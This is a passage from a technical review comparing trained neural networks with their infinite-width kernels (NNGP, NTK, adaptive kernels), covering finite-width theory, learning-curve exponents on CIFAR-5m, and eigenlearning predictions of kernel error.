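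Expectation propagation ranks strings fairly well but underestimates their probabilities. The team corrected this by multiplying all the probabilities in an experiment by a constant, which was 3.59 for the fully connected networks on digits, 97 for a small radar dataset with 301 training examples, and 115,000 for the LSTM. After this correction, the results can show whether the NNGP and the optimiser prefer the same strings, but not whether their probabilities agree in size. The method also gives probabilities only for strings that the optimiser found, so it can't directly reveal a likely string that training misses.

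All of these tasks are easy, with two classes and, apart from the noisy labels, errors below 7%. Easy tasks were unavoidable because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed. The datasets don't include CIFAR-10, where the gaps between kernels and pooled networks are largest. The main experiment changed the width as well as the training method, comparing networks of 1,024 units with an infinite one. It had about ten training images per hidden unit, so it wasn't in the regime where the NNGP limit is supposed to apply.

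### Why the limit needs many more units than images

If a network with one hidden layer has its hidden weights fixed at random values and its output weights are still random, its output is a Gaussian process whose kernel is an average over its N hidden units. The NNGP kernel is the average over infinitely many units. The two kernels differ by an amount of order 1/√N, so a finite network can have any of many slightly different kernels, depending on its hidden weights.

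Aitchison (2020), in *Why bigger is not always better*, showed that in deep linear networks (networks without a nonlinearity) the variance of a kernel entry is proportional to the depth divided by the width. With ten layers of 200 units, a diagonal entry that averages 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.3. Aitchison treats this spread as flexibility, because Bayesian conditioning can favour the kernels that suit the labels. At infinite width the kernel is fixed, so conditioning on the data cannot change it.

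His toy example has 20 training inputs with four dimensions each, ten outputs and one hidden linear layer. When a small network of the same kind generated the targets, the Bayesian model with the same width as that network performed best. When he altered the inputs so that no model in the class was correct, one width still performed best, and wider models did worse. These examples are very small, but they show that extra width can hurt under exact Bayesian inference.

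How far the labels move the kernel depends on n/N. The simplest change to a kernel is to multiply it by a number q. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that random weights produce a factor q as roughly exp(−N(q − 1 − ln q)/2). For N = 1,000 and q = 1.5, the exponent is −47, so a kernel 50% larger than average is extremely rare among random networks. To compensate, each of ten training images would have to make the larger kernel more likely by a factor of e^4.7, or about 110. With 1,000 images, each has to contribute a factor of only 1.05. If N goes to infinity with n fixed, the prior dominates and q stays at 1. If n/N is fixed, which physicists call the proportional regime, the effects of the prior and the labels stay in balance however large the network is.

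The limit requires far more units than images, but that may not be enough. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained networks 10,000 units wide on about 667 simulated examples. The networks' root mean squared error was 0.19 to 0.21, about three times that of the NNGP or NTK predictions, both close to 0.063. They conclude that the equivalence between networks and kernels does not hold well in practice.

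The experiment is less damaging than it seems because its targets were random draws from a Gaussian process with an NTK as its covariance, which made kernel regression the best possible method for them. A single network's predictions also vary with its random starting weights. And training at a small learning rate of 0.002 for a fixed number of passes may have stopped short of the full training that the theorem assumes.

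### One number for a fully connected network

Exact results for finite Bayesian networks exist only when the networks are linear. The kernel of each layer then follows a Wishart distribution, the distribution of a sum of products of normal variables. Baglioni and colleagues assume that the kernels of a nonlinear network fluctuate around the NNGP kernel in the same way, an approximation they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz.

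For a fully connected network with one output, all the effects of finite width then reduce to one factor q for each hidden layer. Only the product Q of these factors enters the predictions, because the network behaves like a Gaussian process with the kernel QK, where K is the NNGP kernel. The values of q minimise

Σ (q − ln q) + (1/N) [ln det(I + QK/s²) + tᵀ(QK + s²I)⁻¹t]

where the sum runs over the layers, and K and t are the kernel matrix and labels of the training images. The sum over layers comes from the random weights and keeps each q near 1. The terms in square brackets come from the data and grow in proportion to n.

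With one hidden layer and almost no label noise, the minimum has a simple formula. Write r for n/N, and m for tᵀK⁻¹t/n, which measures how large the labels are compared with what the NNGP expects. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q = ½ [1 − r + √((1 − r)² + 4rm)]

Labels drawn from the NNGP would have m close to 1, and q would then be close to 1 at any width. If m is 4 and there are as many images as hidden units, q = √4 = 2. When r is close to zero, q is close to 1. As r grows, q approaches m, so the scale of a narrow network's kernel adapts to the labels.

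The effect on predictions follows from putting QK in place of K in the posterior mean:

f(x*) = K(x*, D) (K(D, D) + (s²/Q) I)⁻¹ t

This is the NNGP's prediction with its noise constant s² divided by Q. When s² is zero, Q cancels and the mean equals the NNGP's, as Aiudi and colleagues found for one hidden layer. The posterior variance is then Q times the NNGP's. The expected squared error of one sampled network is the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so the NNGP can give the wrong error for individual networks even if its mean is exactly right.

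This may be why Mingard and colleagues saw such good agreement with ten images per hidden unit. If finite width leaves the mean of a fully connected network almost unchanged, it can alter the probabilities of the strings only through the variance. But ten images per hidden unit is well above the ratios at which Baglioni and colleagues tested their theory on fully connected networks.

Their tests used networks of 200 units per layer and up to about ten layers, on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on artificial data. They sampled the networks' weights from the exact posterior with long Monte Carlo runs, without an optimiser. The NNGP predicted the error steadily less accurately as depth and n/N increased. Averaged over the datasets, the rescaled kernel accounted for 95% to 99% of the difference between the NNGP and the sampled networks.

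The theory fails in two situations, both involving many layers and a large n/N. On random inputs with 2.5 examples per unit, its predictions diverged from the samples beyond three layers. The second failure occurred in ReLU networks with at least six layers, trained on cars and planes from CIFAR-10 with 2.5 images per unit and very little noise. The sampling runs first settled at the error that the theory predicts, in some cases for millions of steps, then dropped to a much lower training error and, in some cases, a lower test error.

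The drop became more pronounced as n and N increased together, and it appeared with four sampling algorithms. Deep Bayesian networks can therefore find solutions that neither the NNGP nor its rescaled version describes. Whether ordinary training finds the same solutions is an open question.

### Convolutional networks gain more than a rescaling

In a convolutional network, finite width changes the form of the kernel as well as its scale. Baglioni and colleagues find that the kernel of a CNN-VEC with one hidden layer and a finite number of channels is a weighted sum over all pairs of positions, with data-dependent weights q_ij. At infinite width the matrix of these weights is the identity, so only matching positions contribute.

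In the earlier four-pixel example, the infinite CNN-VEC kernel gave a dot and its shifted copy a similarity of zero. With finitely many channels, the similarity becomes 0.5 × q₁₂, where 0.5 is the dot's similarity to itself. If the training labels raise q₁₂ from 0 to 0.4, the similarity rises to 0.2, and training on one dot now affects the prediction for the other. So comparisons between positions, which vanish in the infinite limit, contribute at finite width by an amount that depends on the labels.

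A weighting of this kind changes the posterior mean as well as the variance, and it doesn't cancel when the noise is zero. To test this, the team sampled convolutional networks with 125 channels per layer, trained on 500 images of clothing. The average predictions for individual test images differed appreciably from the NNGP's. The theory reproduced much of the difference for two networks that separated pullovers from coats, but overestimated many of the differences for a third network that sorted all ten classes.

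Finite width can change the mean prediction without improving it. In both pullover-and-coat experiments, networks with fewer channels fitted the training images more closely but had higher test error. In the ten-class experiment, test accuracy peaked slightly at an intermediate width. Finite width alone therefore does not explain why trained CNN-VECs outperform their kernels by such large margins on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Those networks were trained on 50 to 100 times as many images as these experiments used, and their gains depended heavily on the learning rate, weight decay and early stopping, which have no counterpart in exact Bayesian sampling.

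### Keeping feature learning at infinite width

Infinite width removes feature learning only under the standard scaling of the output, where shifts of about 1/√N in each hidden unit are enough to fit the labels. If the output is divided by a further √N, the same shifts change it by only 1/√N, so each unit must change by an amount that does not shrink with width to fit the labels. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, use this scaling, known as the mean-field or maximal update parameterisation. They divide the standard output by γ₀√N, where the constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning, and raise the learning rate in proportion to N so that training doesn't slow down. As γ₀ goes to zero, the network returns to the lazy regime. This is consistent with experiments by Geiger and colleagues, in which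 networks switched regimes when the output multiplier was proportional to 1/√N, so the new scaling keeps the network at that boundary as it widens.

The infinitely wide network is still a kernel method, but its kernel now depends on the labels. Lauditi and colleagues derive two versions of this kernel. The adaptive Bayesian kernel describes networks trained with added noise until they sample from a posterior. The adaptive NTK describes networks trained by gradient descent with weight decay and no noise. Without weight decay, the influence of the random starting weights never fades, and the final network is not a kernel predictor. They confirm this with a two-layer network of 5,000 units trained on 300 images.

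For one hidden layer, the adaptive Bayesian kernel Φ works as follows. Under the NNGP, a hidden unit's inputs on the n training images follow a fixed normal distribution. In the feature-learning limit with unit weight decay, the probability of a unit whose responses to those images form the vector φ is multiplied by

exp(½ γ₀² (φ·u)²), with u = (Φ + s²I)⁻¹ t

and then normalised. Units whose responses line up with the labels become more common, and Φ is the average of φφᵀ over this altered population. Since u depends on Φ and Φ depends on u, a computer has to find both together. Setting γ₀ to zero makes the factor equal to 1 and gives back the NNGP.

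A linear network with one hidden layer, uncorrelated inputs and no noise illustrates the size of the effect. Its kernel grows only in the direction of the labels, by a factor of (1 + √(1 + 4γ₀²))/2, which is 1.08 for γ₀ = 0.3 and 1.62 for γ₀ = 1.

The main experiment on real images used two classes of CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and cars, and a two-layer fully connected network of 5,000 units with γ₀ = 0.3. The adaptive kernels closely predicted the trained networks' test loss. Both adaptive kernels had a lower loss than the NNGP at larger n, but the NNGP did better in a small range of low n. Lauditi and colleagues attribute the NNGP's advantage there to overfitting by the network, which adapts its features to peculiarities of the training set when it has little data. The crossover in n therefore occurs with the architecture held fixed and comes from feature learning alone.

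The evidence for deeper networks is weaker. For a network with five hidden layers trained on 1,000 images, the team started their solver from the trained network's own kernels with some noise added. The solver stayed close to those kernels, so they are consistent with the theory, but this doesn't show that the theory could have predicted them from the data alone.

Adaptive kernels are also much less convenient stand-ins than the NNGP. Their equations involve an n × n matrix for every layer and a second set of matrices that enforce consistency. Baglioni and colleagues point out that solving these equations is not fundamentally simpler than sampling the network's weights when n and N are comparable.

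### Does the average prediction change?

Lauditi and colleagues find that feature learning changes a fully connected network's average prediction, while several papers on the proportional regime say that it stays the same as the NNGP's. Among the latter is *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* by Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), which analyses Bayesian networks with one hidden layer. The two sides take different limits:

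| Source | Output scaling | Growth of N and n | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corti and colleagues | Standard | Together, n/N fixed | NNGP's, with rescaled noise |
| Baglioni and colleagues, fully connected | Standard and mean-field | Together, n/N fixed | NNGP's, with rescaled noise |
| Baglioni and colleagues, convolutional | Standard | Together, n/N fixed | Differs from the NNGP's |
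| Lauditi and colleagues | Mean-field | N to infinity, n fixed | Differs from the NNGP's |

The hidden layers can change even when the prediction does not. Corti and colleagues calculated the distance between the average hidden activations for images of aeroplanes and cars. For each hidden unit, the labels shift the similarity of two images by only about 1/N. But the shift is upward for images of the same class and downward for images of different classes, so it adds up over units and pairs. The distance peaks at an intermediate noise level, and the peak nearly vanishes if the labels are random. The hidden weights also become correlated with each other. So in this theory the network learns features, but they have almost no effect on its average prediction.

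In a linear network, the kernel can change without changing the average prediction. Suppose the output is f(x) = v·Wx and the labels have no noise. Any test input is a linear combination of the training inputs plus a part perpendicular to all of them. The labels determine the output on the combination exactly. In the perpendicular directions, the data leave W random with mean zero, so that part contributes nothing on average. The average prediction is therefore the same for every width and output scaling, even if the kernel has grown by 62% in the direction of the labels.

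A nonlinear network's mean is not guaranteed to stay unchanged. The Wishart ansatz treats the network's kernel fluctuations as if they came from a linear network, so the theory largely assumes that the mean is unchanged. The accuracy of this assumption must depend on the task, since rescaling a fixed kernel could hardly produce the gains that Göring and colleagues found on functions of a few input directions.

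Baglioni and colleagues tested networks with mean-field scaling (γ₀ = 1) and four hidden layers on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. These networks had a much lower error than networks with standard scaling, almost entirely because predictions varied less between sampled networks. The error of the average prediction was similar. The last hidden layer had clearly sorted the images by class, yet a kernel without this structure predicted the test error well.

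Lauditi and colleagues report a gap between their adaptive kernels and the NNGP's mean on the same pair of classes, so variance cannot be the whole explanation in their experiment. Their network had one hidden layer instead of four, with 5,000 units. Some of the gap could still come from the noise constant, because in the proportional theory a finite network acts like an NNGP with a different s². An NNGP held at the original s² would therefore look worse than one with s² tuned separately. Varying n/N on a single architecture and comparing against a separately tuned NNGP would show how much of the gap remains for feature learning to explain.

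## How the gap changes from ten thousand examples to millions

In the finite-width theories, the ratio of training images to width, n/N, determines how far a network departs from its kernel. At fixed width, the departure should therefore grow with the number of training images. Learning curves that span several orders of magnitude in n can test this, whereas a comparison at a single n cannot.

### Reading a learning curve as a power law

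Over a wide range of n, the test error of many models roughly follows a power law:

error(n) = A n^(−a)

The constant A sets the level of the error, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls as n grows. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the error by 10^(−a), so the curve is a straight line with slope −a on logarithmic axes. According to *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), the exponents matter a great deal when deciding whether to scale up a model, because they determine how much additional data will reduce the error.

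Two hypothetical predictors both misclassify 20% of test images after training on 1,000 examples, but one has an exponent of 0.2 and the other 0.4.

| n | Error, exponent 0.2 (%) | Error, exponent 0.4 (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.7 | 50.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 12.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 6.3 |

The predictor whose error falls more slowly has the lower error at 100 examples, but at 100,000 its error is 100^(0.4 − 0.2) ≈ 2.5 times the other's. It needs 10 million examples to match the error the other reaches with 100,000.

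A gap is much easier to close when the ratio of the two error rates stays fixed than when it grows with n. If both error rates fell as n^-0.4 and one predictor always made 1.25 times as many errors as the other, it could catch up at any n with 1.75 times as many examples. When the exponents differ, the multiple of examples needed grows with n.

Squared error and the share of misclassified images usually fall at different rates as n grows, so it is hard to infer one exponent from the other. Learning curves can also be flatter at very small n, and they flatten again as a model approaches the lowest error it can reach, so a measured exponent can depend on the range of n used to fit it.

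### A network and its own NTK

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compared the exponents of a convolutional network, its infinite-width NTK and its empirical NTK, which is the gradient kernel of a finite network at its random starting weights. Keeping that kernel fixed gives a model much like the linearised networks of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

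Vyas and colleagues needed far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so they used CIFAR-5m, which *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) introduced. It has 6 million synthetic images, 5 million of them for training. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a classifier with 98.5% accuracy labeled them. The team used only the dogs and horses, to keep the kernel computations manageable. Their network used the Myrtle design, with 64 channels in its first layer and average pooling. For a second task, deciding whether a house number's digit is odd or even, they used a five-layer CNN with a flattened output.

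All three models used squared-error loss and the same optimiser, settings and NTK scaling, so they would become identical at infinite width. Training stopped at each model's lowest test error. The exponents below are for classification error.

| Task | Network | Infinite NTK | Empirical NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs or horses, Myrtle CNN | 0.307 | 0.213 | 0.185 |
| Odd or even house numbers, five-layer CNN | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

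On dogs and horses, the network needs about 10 times as many images to halve its error, the infinite NTK about 26 times and the empirical NTK about 42 times. These figures assume that error follows a pure power law in the number of images. Vyas and colleagues instead fitted A(1/n + α)^a, where the constant α lets the error level off, so the fitted exponent is larger than the average slope on a log-log plot. The network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 images to 4.1% with 64,000, an average slope of 0.27.

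On images of house numbers, the network outperformed the infinite NTK even with small training sets. On images of dogs and horses, it did not outperform the kernel at first, but networks of moderate width did by 4,000 training images.

Vyas and colleagues then varied the network's training on the dog and horse task. The infinite NTK's exponent stayed at 0.213, or 0.219 without early stopping.

| Change to the network | Exponent |
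|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| 16 channels in the first layer | 0.276 |
| 1,024 channels in the first layer | 0.279 |
| All images in every gradient step | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| 512 channels, no early stopping | 0.292 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |

Only the learning rate makes much difference. All the networks trained below the critical learning rate, so they did not need the very large steps that helped in the 2020 comparison on CIFAR-10. But at the lowest rate, the network's exponent is slightly below the infinite NTK's. Vyas and colleagues doubt that a high learning rate is essential. On an artificial task, they lowered the rate until the results stopped changing, and the network still beat both kernels. They did not have enough compute to run that test on images.

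Width has little effect on the exponent between 16 and 1,024 channels, but it does affect the error at a fixed n. With 4,000 images, the error of the dog and horse network first fell as the network widened, then rose towards the higher error of the infinite NTK. The rise was stronger on the house numbers, with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. Pooled networks in the 2020 comparison kept improving with width, but they trained on 45,000 images and may not have been wide enough relative to n for the error to start rising.

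These experiments cover two tasks with two classes each. Vyas and colleagues do not mention whitening the images, which considerably raised the accuracy of pooled kernels in other work. Whitening might lower the kernels' error and perhaps make the curve steeper. The kernels are NTKs, and the NNGP's exponents could differ even though its scores on CIFAR-10 were close to the NTK's.

### Giving the kernel a head start

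A fixed kernel might do poorly only because it comes from random weights. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained a network on m images and computed its gradient kernel (the after-kernel) at the final weights. They then used it as a fixed kernel for a new problem with n images.

When the two sets were the same, the after-kernel's error was close to the network's at every n. So the network's advantage over its starting kernel comes from the change in the kernel during training. If the kernel stopped changing beyond some number of images, a kernel trained on that many could stand in for the network at every larger n.

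The error of the after-kernel fitted to 500 images instead kept falling as the network it came from was trained on more data, up to about a million images. The team also measured learning curves for after-kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images (the figure caption gives 32,000 for the second). The exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, compared with 0.307 for the network.

Both exponents are lower than the untrained kernel's 0.185, but this does not make the after-kernels worse models. They come from networks that had already trained on thousands of labels, so their error starts low and has less room to fall with a few thousand more. Because their exponents are low, a network trained on enough data overtakes them. To match the network's error as n grows, the kernel would have to change with n.

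The kernel also changes throughout training. With 64,000 images, the network and its empirical NTK behaved alike for about the first 140 gradient steps, or half a pass through the data. After that, the error of kernels taken from the network at successive points in training fell steadily on logarithmic axes for the rest of the 32 passes examined.

### Kernels on millions of images

Vyas and colleagues' curves for the network stop well short of a million images. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues ran regression with three kernels on up to 5 million images from CIFAR-5m.

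The first obstacle is the size of the kernel matrix, which has 25 trillion entries for 5 million images. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but that half still takes about 100 terabytes in double precision. The team split it into around 500,000 blocks of 5,000 × 5,000 entries, which machines could compute independently and save to disk. This step took the most computation. The Myrtle kernel takes about 300 GPU hours for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, and the number of entries grows with the square of the number of images. At the same rate, 1.6 million images would take roughly 200,000 GPU hours.

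The second obstacle is that solving for the coefficients directly takes time proportional to n³. Adlam and colleagues instead used conjugate gradients, an iterative method. It starts from a guess, measures how far the resulting predictions are from the training labels, and corrects the guess in a direction chosen not to undo earlier corrections. Each step multiplies the kernel matrix by one vector, which takes time proportional to n², and the method stops when the remaining error is small enough.

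The number of steps depends on how widely the matrix's eigenvalues are spread, and for these kernels they span several orders of magnitude. The team greatly reduced the number of steps by using a preconditioner, a rough approximation to the matrix that is easy to invert and evens out the eigenvalues.

With 1.6 million images, the team also tried two approximations that summarise the full matrix using up to 50,000 reference images, and two that split the data into blocks of up to 50,000. All four had clearly higher error than conjugate gradients, so such approximations can make a kernel look worse than it is.

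The squared error of all three kernels fell as a power law as the training set grew by four to five orders of magnitude, after a slower decline between 10 and 100 images. On held-out CIFAR-5m images, the exponents were 0.09 for a fully connected kernel with three hidden layers, 0.10 for an eight-layer CNN-VEC kernel and 0.13 for the ten-layer Myrtle kernel. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the squared error by 19%, 21% and 26% respectively. The exponents were lower on real CIFAR-10 images and lowest on CIFAR-10.1. They can't be compared with the much larger exponents of Vyas and colleagues' kernels, which describe classification error on two classes rather than squared error on ten.

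The kernels' performance shows no sign of levelling off, and Adlam and colleagues expect more data to bring significant further gains. They did not plot a finite network's curve on CIFAR-5m, so their results don't show whether networks improve faster than kernels over the same range.

Their table of scores does list one network trained on CIFAR-5m, a ResNet18, which nearly matched the Myrtle kernel's accuracy with 32 times fewer original images. The network scored 89.4% on CIFAR-5m test images against the kernel's 89.5%, and 89.0% on CIFAR-10 against 89.1%. Its scores come from *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, where it trained on 50,000 images with standard augmentation, while the kernel trained on 1.6 million. Some of the network's advantage comes from augmentation and some from the different architecture, so the factor of 32 does not measure feature learning alone. A larger network in the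 same paper, a wide ResNet with stronger augmentation, reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10 from 50,000 synthetic images.

### Augmentation with the full matrix

With the same solver, Adlam and colleagues could test data augmentation more fairly than the 2020 comparison, which gave each augmented copy of CIFAR-10 its own kernel matrix. They put all the copies into one matrix, expanding the 50,000 images to a million with random crops, mirror images and changes of colour and contrast. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images.

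| Architecture | Kernel, separate copies (%) | Kernel, one matrix (%) | Kernel, CIFAR-5m (%) | Network, augmented images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 62.4 | 64.1 | 69.9 (2 million images) | 69.4 |
| CNN-VEC | 73.2 | 81.3 | 83.4 (5 million images) | 85.6 |
| Pooled CNN | 84.8 | 91.2 | 89.1 (1.6 million images) | 96.0 |

The joint solution cut the CNN-VEC kernel's deficit from 12.4 points to 4.3. Much of the gap in the 2020 study therefore seems to come from computational limits, though the two teams also augmented their images differently. The fully connected kernel's deficit fell less, from 7.0 points to 5.3.

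The pooled row mixes several designs. The 84.8% comes from a CNN-GAP kernel and the 96.0% from a ten-layer Myrtle network. The 91.2%, the highest accuracy for a kernel method at the time, comes from a modified Myrtle kernel tuned on 1,280 images. That kernel still makes more than twice as many errors as the network.

Without augmentation, pooled kernels can perform about as well as trained networks on a moderately large dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 100,000 training images, the tuned kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. Adlam and colleagues compare this with published scores of 43.1% for a ResNet-18 and 45.4% for a more recent convolutional design, both trained without augmentation. Other researchers trained those networks, so the comparison shows that the kernel is competitive but not how it compares with the finite network it corresponds to. Tiny ImageNet may also still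 count as a small dataset for this purpose, because it has only 500 images per class.

### Where the curves separate

Göring and colleagues measure the value of learned features directly from two learning curves. Their feature-learning gap at n examples is

Δ(n) = error of the NTK's average prediction − error of the trained network

A positive gap means the network does better than its own kernel. This advantage has been called the quality of the learned features, as distinct from the strength of feature learning, which is how far the network's internal representations move during training.

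On CIFAR-10, as on artificial functions, the strength of feature learning was a poor proxy for the performance gap between network and kernel. Göring and colleagues measured strength in a CNN by how much the empirical NTK changed during training, and in a ResNet by how many components of the last layer's kernel account for 95% of the network's output. Neither measure distinguished networks trained on true labels from networks trained on shuffled ones.

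Their learning curves separate at very different points depending on the task:

- A wide ResNet on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an error similar to its NTK's until about 10,000 images, after which the network pulled ahead.
- A fully connected network with four hidden layers of 400 units pulled away at about 1,000 examples on two kinds of artificial function.

One of these functions takes 30 inputs, each 1 or −1, and adds up eight products of them. The products form a staircase, in which one is a single input, another multiplies it by a second input, another multiplies those two by a third, and so on. Each product uses at least one input that the earlier ones did not. A network can learn the first product and use it to find the next, while the fixed kernel of a fully connected network treats all products of the same length alike and can't use the earlier ones to find the later ones.

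The similarity on CIFAR-10 up to 10,000 images may be partly due to the training recipe. The wide ResNet made 200 passes through the data in batches of 128, so with 1,000 images it took only about 1,600 gradient steps. As in the small-data experiments, longer training might have helped the network, and the curves would then have separated with fewer training images.

Network width could also shift the crossover. With the scaling that preserves feature learning, the point where the curves for artificial data separate stopped depending on width once the network was wide enough, which fits the adaptive kernels of Lauditi and colleagues. It did depend on width under the standard scaling. Göring and colleagues attribute this to poorly chosen training settings, but the point would also be expected to shift if wider networks were approaching a fixed kernel, as the networks of Vyas and colleagues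 did.

### Tasks on which the kernel wins

More data does not always favour the network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced their labels with ones that suit a kernel. Every kernel has a sequence of eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs, and it learns the earlier ones from fewer examples. The team computed the eigenfunctions of a network's empirical NTK at its starting weights, labelled each image by the sign of one eigenfunction, and trained both the network and its linearised version on these labels.

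Both models did worse on the later eigenfunctions, so the kernel correctly predicted which tasks would be difficult for the network. But the linearised models were far more accurate. On the 400th eigenfunction, a ResNet18 reached 64.7% and its linearised version 92.8%, where guessing gives about 50%.

The network did worse than its linearised version because its kernel changed during training. The kernel quickly aligned with the training labels, which let the network fit them much faster than the linearised version, but the new kernel generalised badly on this task. When the team fixed the kernel at its final state and trained on the same labels again, it reached only 57.8%. On the ordinary classes of CIFAR-10, the same kind of kernel change greatly improved some networks.

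Practical tasks are unlikely to have labels built from a network's own starting kernel, so the size of the kernel's lead means little. The experiment is more useful as evidence that features learned from the training labels can be worse than random ones. Trained networks can also beat the kernel on tasks designed around it. On tasks where the classes differed along a single input direction that the NTK ranks as easy, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that convolutional networks did much better than their linearised versions.

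Theory partly predicts when the exponent should change. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) analyses a solvable model in which feature learning raises the exponent for training time, but only on tasks that are hard for the starting kernel. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-5m, convolutional networks with strong feature learning eventually improved faster than the model predicts.

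### What counts as a modest n

The learning curves put the end of the kernel's useful range at different places for different architectures.

| Architecture and task | Where the network pulls ahead of its kernel |
|---|---|
| FCN, CIFAR-10 without augmentation | Not by 45,000 images |
| FCN, functions of a few inputs (Göring and colleagues) | About 1,000 examples |
| CNN-VEC, odd or even house numbers (Vyas and colleagues) | Already ahead on small training sets |
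| Pooled Myrtle CNN, dogs or horses (Vyas and colleagues) | By 4,000 images |
| Wide ResNet, ten classes of CIFAR-10 (Göring and colleagues) | About 10,000 images |

On ordinary photographs, the kernel can match a fully connected network up to the full size of CIFAR-10 if neither model uses augmentation. Adlam and colleagues measured the kernel on up to millions of images, but without a matching curve for the network, we can't tell where the two would cross. When the target function depends on only a few inputs, the same architecture outperforms its kernel after about a thousand examples.

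Results for pooled networks and ResNets suggest that networks pull ahead of their kernels at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 images. The lower end is the safer estimate, because the higher figure comes from a network that may have trained too briefly on small sets, and a well-trained pooled network in the small-data experiments was already slightly ahead of its kernel at ten images.

For the CNN-VEC, training set size alone does not predict whether the kernel or the network will do better, because the result also depends on the task, the depth and how the network is trained. The kernel did worse than the network on small sets of house-number images, but on all of CIFAR-10 it did better than eight-layer networks trained with a small learning rate and no regularisation.

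## Model problems in which the crossover can be calculated

Measured learning curves show roughly the training-set size at which trained networks begin to outperform their kernels on images, but not why it happens at that size. On artificial problems, where the inputs are usually random vectors and the labels come from a known function, theorists can calculate how many examples a kernel needs, and sometimes how many any method would need.

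### Eigenfunctions and learnability

An eigenfunction of a kernel K, for a given distribution of inputs, is a function φ for which the average of K(x, x′)φ(x′) over random inputs x′ equals λφ(x), where λ is the eigenvalue. We number the eigenfunctions φ₁, φ₂, … from the largest eigenvalue down. A target function is a weighted sum of them, f = v₁φ₁ + v₂φ₂ + …, and kernel regression learns the weights of the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first.

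Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, put this in a simple form. They define the learnability of eigenfunction i as

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ)

which is the fraction of v_i that appears, on average, in the kernel's prediction. The threshold κ is the same for all eigenfunctions and solves

L₁ + L₂ + … + s²/κ = n

where s² is the diagonal regularisation. As n grows, κ falls, and more eigenfunctions rise above it. If s² is zero, the learnabilities add up to exactly n. A kernel with n examples therefore has n units of learnability to divide among all its eigenfunctions, and raising one eigenvalue lowers the learnability of the others.

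For labels without noise, the expected squared error on new inputs is

[n/(n − Σ L_i²)] × Σ (1 − L_i)² v_i²

The sum on the right is the part of the target that the kernel misses. The factor in front is always above 1 because the missed part acts like label noise and disturbs the part the kernel learns.

Suppose a kernel has ten eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand with eigenvalue 0.001, and the predictor uses no regularisation. The target has a mean square of 1 and combines eigenfunctions from only one of the two groups.

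| n | Learnability, first group | Learnability, second group | Error, target in first group | Error, target in second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.916 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.090 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.490 | 0.000002 | 0.52 |

With 20 examples, the kernel has almost learned a target in the first group. On a target in the second group, its error is 1.70, worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The two cases differ only in the target's position among the kernel's eigenfunctions.

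Simon and colleagues proved the conservation law. In a toy problem with ten points on a circle, the learnabilities of trained wide networks also summed to about n. Simon and colleagues did not prove the error formula, whose derivation replaces the eigenfunctions with independent normal variables. The formula has still predicted kernel errors well in many experiments, even at modest n.

### Learning curves from the statistics of images

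Using the formula normally requires computing a large kernel matrix and decomposing it to find the eigenfunctions. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step with an approximation for kernels whose values stay the same when all inputs rotate together. These include the NNGP and NTK of fully connected networks.

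Let z₁, z₂, … be an image's principal components, its coordinates along the directions in which the images vary most, each rescaled to have variance 1. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances before rescaling. The kernel's eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials (1, z, (z² − 1)/√2, …) in the different zᵢ. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree ℓ is a constant c_ℓ, which depends on the kernel, times each γᵢ raised to the product's degree in zᵢ. For example, z₁z₂ has the eigenvalue c₂γ₁γ₂.

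Suppose c₁ = c₂ = 1 and the variance is 0.3 along the first direction and 0.001 along the hundredth. Then the quadratic term in z₁ has eigenvalue 0.09, and the linear term in z₁₀₀ has eigenvalue 0.001. The kernel therefore learns a quadratic function of the strongest direction long before it learns a linear function of a weak one. Whitening raises the small variances relative to the large ones, which may partly explain why it helped the kernels so much on CIFAR-10.

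Karkada and colleagues measured the data's covariance, estimated how much of the target lies along each polynomial, and put the results into the error formula. The predicted learning curves matched kernel regression on CIFAR-5m, images of house numbers and small ImageNet images, both for artificial polynomial targets and for two-class tasks with real labels. Because the estimate used 80,000 labelled samples and 30,000 polynomials, the method is more useful for explaining a learning curve than for forecasting one from a small dataset.

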